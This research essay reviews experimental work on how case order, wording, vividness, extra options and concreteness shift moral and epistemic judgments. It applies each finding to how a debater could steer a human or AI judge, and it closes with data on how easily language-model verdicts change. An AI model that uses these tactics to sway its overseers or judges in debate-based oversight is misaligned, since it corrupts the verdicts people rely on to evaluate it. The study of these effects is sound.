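Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether order also changes the general principles that people accept. They tested professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics on three types of case. The first type concerned the doctrine of double effect, as Switch and Footbridge do. The second concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and the third concerned moral luck, the question of whether someone deserves more blame when the same conduct happens to turn out worse.

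All three groups showed order effects of similar size. People who read Footbridge first tended to rate the push and the switch as equally bad. Only about half of those who read Switch first rated the two acts the same, because many approved of the switch but not of the push.

At the end, the participants answered an abstract question about whether a person's death is morally better, worse or the same when it is the means of saving several others rather than a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" amounts to endorsing the doctrine of double effect. By this point everyone had read the same cases, but in different orders.

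According to Schwitzgebel's post, 62% of the philosophers who read Switch before Footbridge endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Footbridge first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

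Schwitzgebel argues that order first changed the judgments about the cases, and some philosophers then chose a principle to fit them. Those who had rated the push worse than the switch needed a principle that distinguished the two, such as the doctrine of double effect, while those who had rated them equally did not. As Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out, few people believe that the order of two cases should affect which principle governs them, and judgments that came from stable principles would not depend on their order.

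Jeremy Pierce, a reader of the post, objected that looking for the principle behind one's judgments may be a proper way of doing ethics, not a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that people may reach a true principle this way and even defend it soundly, but that the principle is probably not what produces their judgments if their acceptance of it depends heavily on something they would not regard as relevant. His reply matters more than the objection in a debate, because two judges could read the same cases and come away with different principles.

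Order had opposite effects in two sets of cases about acting and failing to act, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman could conclude little about the related principle.

The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' answers to the abstract question. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not connect it with stories they had read much earlier in the questionnaire. A debater can make that connection clear by stating the principle right after the cases that suggest it. A judge without philosophical training might then be as easy to sway as the philosophers were, though this is a guess.

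A debater gains more by changing which principle the judge accepts than by changing the verdict on one case, because a principle applies to every case that either side raises later and may itself be in dispute. If the debate were about whether the doctrine of double effect is true, a debater defending it before a philosopher should present Switch first, and a debater attacking it should present Footbridge first. Based on the experiment, the order alone could change the chance that the judge accepts the doctrine by 16 percentage points.

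A principle also makes the verdict easier to defend. A judge who condemns turning the trolley in the Loop only because Footbridge came just before it may struggle to justify doing so, but one who has accepted the doctrine can derive the verdict from it. Anyone who checks the reasoning will then find a respectable argument, with no sign that another order might have led to another principle.

The best order depends on what the debater wants to change. Reading Footbridge first lowers approval of Switch, but reading Switch first increases support for the doctrine. Alice could use both effects by presenting Switch, then Footbridge, then the principle that separates them, and finally the Loop. When the judge reached the Loop, they would have just condemned killing someone as a means, and the principle would give them a reason to condemn it again. The experiments support each step, but they didn't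 test the whole sequence.

### Cases about knowledge

The most disputed order effect in philosophy concerns a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1990, usually called Truetemp. In one later version, a falling rock hits a man called Charles and rewires his brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. He is unaware of this. A few weeks later, his new ability leads him to believe that his room is 71 degrees, and it is. He has no other reason to believe it. Readers are asked whether Charles knows that it is 71 degrees.

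Lehrer thought that Charles does not know the temperature, and used the case against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a sufficiently reliable process. Charles's belief is true and the process that produces it never fails, so reliabilism implies that he does know it.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave students the case of Charles either first or after another case. The other case could be a clear example of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor has read in a leading journal that mixing two disinfectants produces a poisonous gas. Or it could be a clear example of ignorance, in which a man has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Students were less willing to say that Charles knows after reading about the professor, and more willing after reading about the coin.

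A clear case of knowledge made Truetemp look *less* like knowledge by contrast, whereas in the trolley cases, condemning Footbridge makes people more likely to condemn the next act. Swain and colleagues also noticed that Lehrer's book discusses several clear cases of knowledge just before introducing Truetemp. They did not accuse Lehrer of choosing this order on purpose, but thought it might have made readers more willing to reject reliabilism.

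Wright (2010) found similar effects in two experiments with yes-or-no answers. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports that Ziółkowski then tried three times to reproduce the original result with larger samples and failed each time. Ziółkowski and three co-workers later ran three even larger experiments, with 1,626, 740 and 555 participants. The first followed the design of Swain and colleagues, and the other two followed Wright's. The last used a version close to Lehrer's own, in which a surgeon implants a device that produces accurate thoughts about the temperature.

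| Does Charles know the temperature? | Truetemp first | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, average from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Repeat with 1,626 people | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first experiment, share saying yes | not reported | 40% | 55% |
| Repeat with 740 people | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment, share saying yes | not reported | 57% | 84% |
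| Repeat with 555 people | 61% | 65% | 68% |

A clear case of knowledge made almost no difference in any of the three large experiments, so Lehrer does not appear to have influenced readers in this way. A clear case of ignorance raised the share of yes answers by 18 points in the experiment with 740 people but had no significant effect in the other two. Ziółkowski and co-workers lean towards treating the 18-point rise as a false positive. But the difference was in the same direction in both experiments with yes-or-no answers, so a smaller effect remains possible.

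Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, describes similar surprises elsewhere in experimental philosophy. Researchers changed people's situations in ways they had good reason to expect would shift philosophical intuitions, but the intuitions tended not to change. This makes the repeated order effects in trolley experiments more notable, since evidently not every pair of thought experiments produces them.

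### Which orders a debater could use

A debater defending reliabilism could open with the lucky guess about the coin, but it would probably have little effect. The more dependable method is to present a killing that most people condemn before a milder one that they would otherwise accept. Several research groups have found that this order makes people less willing to accept the milder killing. They found the effect among both students and the general public, and in stories without trolleys.

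This method suits only Alice, who argues that an act is wrong and can make it look worse by first presenting something worse still. Bob has no equally good opening, because an act that people approve of does little to improve their opinion of one they condemn. The best he can do is use a case like PosPush, which raised ratings of Switch by 0.41 on a six-point scale in one experiment, or present Switch before Footbridge comes up, if the order of speeches lets him. The effects of order may therefore not cancel out when both debaters choose their cases as well as they can, and the net effect would favour prohibition.

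Some uses of order are arguments rather than steering. Wiegmann and Waldmann mention an advertisement against film piracy that shows someone stealing a car, then a television, then a DVD, and ends with the message that downloading pirated films is stealing. The sequence makes an argument by analogy, and a viewer can reply that copying a film doesn't take it away from anyone. Wiegmann and Waldmann suggest that presenting the clear cases may be more successful than pointing out what they have in common. A debater rewarded for winning has reason to present the cases alone, since the opponent then has no stated analogy to attack.

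Participants in these experiments usually gave a verdict on each case before they saw the next, and in the Göttingen experiment they couldn't go back and change it. Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that participants' ratings might have been different without this constraint. A debate judge may read all the cases before deciding anything, which could matter a good deal. If the order effect depends on committing to a verdict, asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest, could make it stronger.

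## Vivid detail and added options

Besides choosing the wording and order, a debater decides how much of the scene to describe and which options to give the agent. Alice could describe how the man falls from the bridge, and Bob could mention a third track, without changing what happens to the five people or the one.

### Picturing the victim

According to WGBH's *why mental pictures can sway your moral judgment* (2012), Joshua Greene thinks detail might matter because people turn a description into a mental picture and then respond emotionally to the picture. *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (Amit and Greene, 2012) reports three experiments that tested this idea.

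In the first experiment, 51 people took two memory tests, one with coloured shapes and one with words for such shapes. They then rated seven dilemmas, including Footbridge, in which killing one person would save several. People who did relatively better with the shapes approved less of the killing (r = −0.37). This correlation doesn't show whether picturing the scene caused the disapproval, so the second experiment interfered with the picturing. In it, 43 people judged similar dilemmas while keeping track of a series of shapes, a series of words, or nothing. Keeping track of shapes uses some of the visual memory that a mental picture needs, and it made people more willing to accept the killing. Amit and Greene report the ratings as logarithms. If these are to base 10, typical approval was about 3.5 out of 7 with the shapes, 3.0 with the words and 2.9 with no extra task.

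The third experiment asked 370 people online what they had pictured in either Switch or Footbridge. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the one victim and the five others were equally vivid and lower numbers meant the one was more vivid. The average was 2.8 for Footbridge and 3.8 for Switch. People who pictured the one more vividly approved less of the sacrifice, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18), and vividness explained only part of the difference between the two cases. Some participants gave their verdict before describing what they had pictured, so disapproval may also have drawn their attention to the victim.

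Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer (*The perspective-simulating mind*, 2026) asked 156 people how vivid their image was overall and found no robust difference between Switch and Footbridge. The earlier result concerned *whom* people pictured, so this finding doesn't contradict it. They also found that people who pictured Footbridge from the outside thought the push more acceptable than people who pictured it through the agent's eyes. The researchers could not tell whether the viewpoint shaped the judgment or people reconstructed the viewpoint afterwards.

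Experiments in virtual reality, which is more vivid than any text, suggest that making a case more vivid does not always make people less willing to sacrifice someone. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) summarizes four experiments that compared a trolley case in virtual reality with a written version. In all four, people sacrificed the one more often in virtual reality, for example 95% against 76% in a trolley case with 40 participants, and 43% against 31% in Footbridge with 107. Vividness may not be the cause, though, because participants in virtual reality usually have to act, while readers often only judge. The difference could also arise because a simulation shows the five people as clearly as the one, whereas readers of Footbridge mostly picture the man.

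If so, Alice should describe the man in detail and Bob should describe the five. None of these experiments compared a plain text with a more detailed one, which is the choice a debater makes, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. The effect of a text will also vary with the reader. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* proposes that people who are less fluent in a second language form weaker mental images when reading it, and that this is one reason they are more willing to sacrifice the one.

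### General questions and particular crimes

A debater can also choose between asking a general question and telling a story about one person. This difference has been especially important in the free will debate. In a deterministic universe, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Compatibilists think people in such a universe could still be morally responsible for what they do, and incompatibilists deny this.

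In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described a deterministic "Universe A" to students at the University of Utah, then asked different groups different questions about it.

| Question about Universe A | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Is it possible for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions? | 14% |
| Bill wants to be with his secretary, so he fatally stabs his wife and children. Could he be fully morally responsible? | 50% |
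| Bill sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children, for the same reason. Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% |
| Mark cheats on his taxes, as he has often done before. Is it possible that he is fully morally responsible? | 23% |
| Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, as he has often done before. Is it possible that he is fully morally responsible? | 64% |

The contrast between 14% and 72% is the best known, but the two questions differ in more than concreteness. The story about the fire is much longer, and its question asks whether Bill *is* responsible instead of whether he could be. The stabbing is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still 36 percentage points.

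Nichols and Knobe think emotion explains much of this gap. The tax cheat and the rapist are both specific people, but the tax cheat provokes less anger, and far fewer students held him responsible. Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that most people have an incompatibilist theory and that strong emotion interferes with how they apply it. They also consider the opposite view, that emotional reactions are part of how people normally judge responsibility, so the less emotional answers are the misleading ones.

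Later work supports the gap more than it supports this explanation. Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014) describes a study in which Sarkissian and colleagues put the general question to 231 students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Most students in each place gave the incompatibilist answer. But people can give compatibilist answers about particular cases that don't provoke anger. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* cites earlier experiments in which they did so about someone who goes jogging or saves a child from a fire. In *Moral responsibility and free will*, Feltz and Cova (2014) pooled the research on emotion and found that it had little effect on beliefs about free will.

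A debater defending compatibilism should tell the judge about a particular person, preferably a murderer, and an opponent should keep the question general. A murder case may sway some judges more than others. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, which pooled 25 studies with 2,811 participants, found that extraverts were somewhat more likely to give compatibilist answers, and the link seemed strongest for highly emotional acts such as murder.

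### One named child

Charities often describe one child instead of a famine, on the theory that people feel more for an identified victim than for a statistic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people five dollars for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

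*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated two of these experiments with 1,004 people and found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics. Participants said how much they would give but gave no actual money, which might have weakened the effect. But Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs that researchers had published positive results selectively. They suggest that people pay little attention to the number of victims.

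Nichols and Knobe describe a related experiment in which Small and Loewenstein had people play a game where some players cheated the others. Players who had cooperated could then penalize one cheat, identified only by a number drawn from an envelope. They chose harsher penalties and reported more anger if they had already drawn the number than if they were about to draw it. Players learned nothing about the cheat from the number, so the effect can't have come from descriptive detail.

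A debater could rely most on the vividness effect that comes from presenting a particular case instead of a general question. This effect is large and fits results from several research groups. Some evidence suggests that mental images make people less willing to sacrifice someone, but the experiment that tested cause and effect had only 43 participants. A debater has little reason to expect much from giving a victim only a name and an age.

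### Details the judge supplies

No text describes a situation completely, and readers fill the gaps differently. The philosopher J. L. Austin suggested in 1956 that when people seem to disagree about a case, they have usually just imagined it slightly differently. *Goodness behind a wheel* attributes some of this variation to differences in background knowledge, fluency and culture.

Questionnaires rarely reveal what details readers have added to a case. Hansen, Francis and Greening, in *Socratic Questionnaires*, therefore interviewed people through online chats. In the first of three experiments, 40 people judged six short cases, explained their answers and then responded to the mild challenge that other people disagreed. In one case, which resembled Footbridge, the reader works at a nuclear power plant and can prevent a meltdown only by pushing a foreman to his death. The text did not describe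 the foreman's character, but one participant who would have pushed him said she had imagined him as a bad person, which "made it easier to sacrifice him."

In two other cases, a man called Hugo has white plaster walls painted brown, and he says that they are brown. In one version he is looking for a matching rug, and in the other he is answering an official who needs to know whether the plaster is a brown kind that gives off poisonous gas. Participants had to say whether his statement was true. In 14 of the 40 chats, participants changed the story, so people who gave different verdicts were sometimes, in effect, judging different cases. Seven assumed that Hugo didn't know about the white plaster, which the text leaves open, and another decided that he was lying.

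Readers can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Another case concerned how long a game-show contestant needs to think before she *knows* the capital of Tanzania. Of the 137 people interviewed across the three experiments, 66 justified their answers by talking only about how long a contestant would take or what people tend to do. Hansen and colleagues suggest that these people had replaced a difficult question with an easier one.

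This makes it harder to tell what a verdict in a debate is about. Suppose one judge accepts the push in Footbridge because the man seems unpleasant, and another rejects it because they think a human body couldn't stop a trolley. Both read the same words, but the first judge added a fact about the man, and the second dropped the stipulation that his body would stop the trolley. A transcript of the debate wouldn't show this unless somebody asked the judges what they had imagined. Asking reveals such changes but doesn't necessarily alter the verdict. Across their three experiments, Hansen and colleagues found no consistent difference between the answers people gave in chats and in ordinary surveys.

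A debater can exploit gaps in the scenario without stating anything false. If the man's character is unspecified, Bob might say only that he "had been told to stay off the bridge", and leave the judge to conclude that he is partly to blame. Bob could also ask the judge to think of circumstances in which the push would be acceptable. *Imaginative Thought* describes an experiment in which people did this for an act of religious prejudice against a Muslim passenger. They invented facts, for example that the passenger had been rude or threatening. Imagining such circumstances can lead people to change their minds about an act they first condemned, and Alice has no chance to dispute details that the judge invents.

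### More than two options

Most trolley cases offer two choices, and the philosopher Peter Unger noticed that adding more could reverse people's reactions. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he describes a runaway trolley heading for six people. A very heavy man on roller skates is near the track, and you can start his skates by remote control, sending him in front of the trolley. This will stop the trolley but kill him. Unger reports that most people think this is wrong when the only alternative is to let the six die.

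He then adds two intermediate choices.

| What you can do | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The six people on the track |
| Turn the trolley onto a side track | Three people on the side track |
| Send a second, lighter trolley into the first and derail it | Two heavy passengers trapped in the second trolley |
| Start the skates | The man on the skates |

When given all four options, most people told Unger it was all right to start the skates. The first added option resembles Switch, so many readers will accept it. The second already uses people's bodies to stop the trolley, but it kills fewer people than the first, and the skates kill fewer still. By the time readers reach the skates, they are comparing ways to save the six, and killing the skater seems the least harmful. With only two options, they compare killing him with doing nothing.

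Unger thought that the longer list helped people see past distracting features of the case and brought out their deeper values. But the list could equally distract them from what is being done to the skater. Unger's evidence was also informal, consisting of the reactions of people he had asked.

Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) ran a controlled test in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, comparing judgments of a trolley case with two options to judgments of a version with more. They found that the added options made people more willing to approve of sacrificing a heavy man. They call these options irrelevant because the agent can ignore them and they don't change the consequences of sacrificing the man or doing nothing.

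Extra options are sometimes relevant, though. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that an otherwise forbidden act can become permissible when it replaces something worse that one may do to the same person. For example, if you may turn a trolley onto somebody and kill him, you may instead push him into its path so that he loses only a leg. This principle would not justify starting the skates in Unger's case, because none of the other options endangers the skater.

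Reading Switch first does little to make people accept Footbridge, but adding options can raise approval of an act that most people condemn. Bob could add a third track to the Loop, with three people on it, and ask which way the judge would send the trolley. A judge who chooses the track with one heavy man has accepted his death as a means of saving the five, perhaps without considering whether it was permissible to turn the trolley at all. Alice would then want to remove the third track and ask the question again.

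### The experience machine in reverse

Rewriting a thought experiment can change its lesson as well as the verdict. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. While connected, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making friends, but they would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected readers to refuse to connect for life, and concluded that people care about things besides how their lives feel from the inside, such as actually doing what they seem to be doing.

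Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, reversed the case. A stranger tells you that you were connected to such a machine by mistake and that the life you remember is a simulation. You may disconnect, or stay and forget the conversation. De Brigard gave this story to 72 students in three versions. In the version with no details about life outside, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% in the version where they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% in the version where they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

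If people refused Nozick's offer mainly because they valued contact with reality, most of those already in the machine should want to leave, at least when nothing terrible awaits them outside. But about half preferred to stay. De Brigard proposes that people tend to prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real, which is an instance of status quo bias. If so, a refusal to connect is much weaker evidence that reality matters to people.

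The reversed case doesn't show that only experiences matter, however. If only experiences mattered, far more than half of the students should have chosen the pleasanter life in Monaco. Leaving also means giving up friends and projects a person has cared about for years, so someone could value reality highly and still stay. And with only about 24 people in each group, the difference between 46% and 50% is one person.

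In a debate about whether reality matters, one side could present Nozick's version of the experience machine and the other De Brigard's. Both ask the judge to choose between a real life and a simulated one, but they make different answers seem natural. A judge who sees only one version may think their reaction reveals what people value.

Daniel Dennett called a case built to produce a reaction like this an "intuition pump". He introduced the term in 1980 while criticizing John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language. Dennett didn't think all intuition pumps were bad, and used many himself. His advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to treat a case as a device with knobs and turn each one to see whether the intuition survives. De Brigard varied where the person starts, and then what life outside is like. One could also vary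 whether the choice is permanent and whether anybody else depends on the person who connects.

Philosophers vary the details of a thought experiment when they are still making up their minds. Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, distinguish this open-ended use of cases from their use as evidence for or against a view. They note that published work mostly contains the second kind, because philosophers usually write to convince. A debater could explore in the same way before the debate starts, find the version that sways a judge most, and then present only that one.

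## Whether philosophers and AI judges resist these effects

A persuasive version of a case helps a debater only if the judge responds to it, so whoever runs a debate could try to choose judges who are hard to sway. Professional philosophers are obvious candidates, because they know the standard cases and have practice ignoring irrelevant details. But training a debater takes many verdicts, and experts' time is expensive, so AI models may have to supply most of those verdicts. Researchers have tested both kinds of judge, though seldom for the same effects.

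### Philosophers who know the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to give expertise the best chance of helping. They emailed academics in the United States and got answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialized in ethics. The cases closely resembled famous ones, so philosophers could recognize them and guess what came next.

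Half of the participants, chosen at random, were asked to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and thinking about how they would respond to other versions of the case or other descriptions of it. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds, with the text still on the screen, before answering.

Each participant judged Switch and one other trolley case, either Push or Drop, in random order. Push is a version of Footbridge with a hiker wearing a heavy backpack. In Drop, pulling a lever drops a person into the path of the runaway boxcar. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

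| Case | Average when read first | Average when read second | Size of the shift (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just judged a harsher case again rated Switch worse, by about as much as the general public had in the earlier experiments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had some 1,400 participants, enough to detect that Push and Drop also looked slightly less bad after Switch. Bob therefore gains something by presenting Switch first, but Alice gains considerably more by presenting Push or Drop first.

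None of these shifts was detectably smaller among philosophers, although the sample was large enough to have at least a 95% chance of revealing even a small difference. In a separate analysis of whether people gave both cases the same rating, order seemed to affect philosophers slightly less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

Participants then chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble in two disasters modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, an outbreak expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each person read about one disaster in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first disaster they read about, 79% of philosophers who saw the deaths wording chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who saw the lives-saved wording. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Using the earlier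 conversion for wording effects, these gaps are about d = 1.27 for philosophers and 1.13 for the others. Both are close to Tversky and Kahneman's original result and about twice the average for later experiments that reused their problem.

Participants read about two similar disasters with opposite wordings, and the wording affected their answers less in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against the idea that people reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because that reading should have affected answers to both disasters.

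### Reflection, familiarity and stable opinions

People instructed to reflect took about twice as long over the trolley cases and judged Push and Drop more harshly. They were also more likely to see a moral difference between the two cases they read. Only 39% gave both the same rating, compared with 54% of people without the instructions. But the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that among philosophers told to reflect, about 23% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 39% did when it came second.

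Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no smaller order effect among the philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (77%), those who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment (40%), or those who claimed expertise (20%). Wording also had no less influence on the 62% of philosophers who already knew about framing effects.

Specialists in ethics seemed, if anything, easier to sway. The share of ethics professors who gave both trolley cases the same rating rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. For all other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethics professors, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The subgroups were also too small to rule out a modest protective effect, though a large one would probably have shown up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised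 by their own results, and still doubted that the order of two cases would sway someone like Thomson.

They did not replicate the effect of order on philosophers' principles that they had reported in 2012. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect with Switch first and 62% with Switch second. The 95% confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about 6 points for putting Switch first. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. Still, a debater can't count on the order of cases to persuade a philosopher to endorse a principle.

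The choice of cases may be more useful for this purpose. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who read Drop. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, since both use a person's death to stop the boxcar. But people see a bigger difference between Switch and Push than between Switch and Drop, probably because a push involves physical contact, and the doctrine readily explains that difference. So a debater defending the doctrine would do better to illustrate it with Push. Philosophers' answers differed in the same direction, 63% to 57%, but not significantly.

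### Five framing effects in ethicists and laypeople

Philosophers did somewhat better in a later experiment on a wider range of effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann preregistered their study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Moral philosophers and laypeople read five stories and rated how much they agreed with a claim about each one. Half of each group read versions designed to raise agreement, and the other half read versions designed to lower it.

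In the story called Focus, Carl is standing on a pier when a shark swims towards five swimmers. He can draw the shark towards himself by making loud noises, but a fisherman swimming in its path would then die. Participants judged a claim about whether Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the claim ended by saying that this would result in the five swimmers being saved, and for the other half, that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Both groups read the same story, which mentions both outcomes.

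| Story | What varied | Effect on laypeople | Effect on moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the claim mentioned the saving or the killing | Significant | Not significant |
| Prospect | Lives saved or lives lost, as in the disease problem | Significant | Significant |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Decoy | An extra option that makes a similar one look better | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
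| Perspective | Whether the reader or somebody else acts | Not significant | Not significant |

"Weak evidence" here means that the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. Prospect produced the largest effect. Across all five stories, the versions influenced both groups. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

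Philosophers had an advantage over laypeople in Focus and Prospect. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure this was, Wiegmann replied that the advantage in Prospect would survive a correction for testing several effects at once, but the one in Focus would not. Wiegmann still expected to find it again. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage on their versions of the disease problem, but they compared philosophers with other academics. Advanced education in general might therefore explain some of the difference between ethicists and laypeople.

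Horvath and Wiegmann suspect that Perspective has no real effect in either group, and they mention another failed attempt to reproduce the effect reported in earlier, smaller experiments on "you" and "John". Alice and Bob would probably gain little from changing who stands at the switch, though the earlier experiments suggested otherwise.

Added options, however, do sway ethicists. Kauppinen gives figures from the experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, who showed professional ethicists a version of Footbridge with nine people on the track. Of those who saw this case first, 32% accepted pushing the man, compared with 55% of those who had already read a version with six options.

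### What these tests may miss

Some philosophers doubt that such experiments measure philosophical skill. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini discusses the earlier studies of order and of "you" and "Jim", and begins with a puzzle. Most moral philosophers have known these cases for years, so the easiest way for them to answer a survey is to repeat what they already think. If they did that, the order of the cases would make no difference, even if their intuitions were no better than anyone else's. But the order did affect some philosophers' answers.

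Rini considers four explanations. Perhaps these people were not really experts, or they rushed through the survey without recognizing the cases. They may never have settled on an answer, or their answers may change from one occasion to the next. Only the last possibility would threaten the way philosophers work, and only if they didn't know their answers were unstable. Someone who knows they are torn about a case can decline to build a theory on it. Rini uses John Rawls's term "considered judgments" for the confident, stable reactions that philosophers are supposed to rely on.

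The 2015 experiment answers much of this. The order effect was just as large among philosophers who knew the cases, who had been told to think carefully, or who said their opinion was already stable. A defender could still point out that participants reported a stable opinion only after judging the cases, and that nobody had recorded what they thought beforehand. Rini recommended questioning the same philosophers at two times and letting them answer "not sure", but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did neither.

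A "not sure" option could be useful in debate too. Rini cites a survey in which only 47.9% of philosophers simply accepted or rejected turning the trolley, while the rest leaned towards an answer or gave some other response. Rini also cites Jennifer Wright's finding that order had less effect on judgments people felt confident about, although Wright did not test philosophers. If a debate judge could report having no settled reaction to a case, instead of only naming a winner, the verdict could rest less on that case.

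Kauppinen objects that the experiments remove the context in which philosophers use thought experiments. Thomson's readers read Switch while considering whether it can be right to do harm to prevent greater harm, so they know what the case is meant to test. A survey participant reads a story about a trolley without being told its purpose, and may not know what to look for even with extra time.

Kauppinen agrees with Schwitzgebel and Cushman that order mainly sways the weaker intuition, the one about Switch, but offers a less worrying explanation than a wish for consistency. Each trolley case involves moral reasons on both sides, such as saving more people and not harming anyone against their will, and reading Footbridge first makes the reason against harming stand out. In their own work, philosophers can guard against this by comparing a case with several others. They also treat weak intuitions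 with caution, check them against principles, and face critics who ask how two cases differ in a relevant way. Kauppinen therefore predicts that presentation will matter less the more closely a test resembles ordinary philosophical work.

If so, debate might do better than the experiments suggest, since it supplies a question, some principles and a critic. But the debaters write the context, and each will make the reasons on its own side stand out. Kauppinen accepts Rini's related point that philosophers are often most biased by their commitments in the situations where they are best placed to think about a case. Criticism by a whole profession takes years and involves many people, while a debate may end with one judge's verdict. Kauppinen also doubts that anyone can test for this kind of skill except by evaluating the expert's judgments, which makes it hard to confirm that a particular judge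 has it.

### Everyday conflicts retold for AI judges

Researchers can show an AI judge many versions of a case without it remembering the earlier ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others read the posts and decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

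The rewriting took three forms:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added an irrelevant detail such as the weather.
- Changes of viewpoint retold the post without the forum's jargon, either in the first person or as a story about "the main person".
- Persuasion cues added a short remark, such as that everyone the narrator had talked to approved of what they did.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the answer format on a smaller sample. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into a separate message that sets up the model's task, or gave the model the post with no instructions. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict, alongside how often the verdict varied when nothing changed.

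| Model | No change | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
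| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Surface edits made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, so a debater would gain almost nothing by changing a detail such as the weather. Changing the viewpoint altered about a quarter of the verdicts. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of them, and retelling it in the first person changed 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. Some of the effect must therefore come from dropping the forum's language and its usual question, not from the viewpoint.

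The changes were concentrated in cases without a clear culprit. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Rewriting was also most likely to change a model's verdict on posts where the model gave varying answers to identical text. This pattern would help a debater trying to steer a judge, since people most want debates on hard questions.

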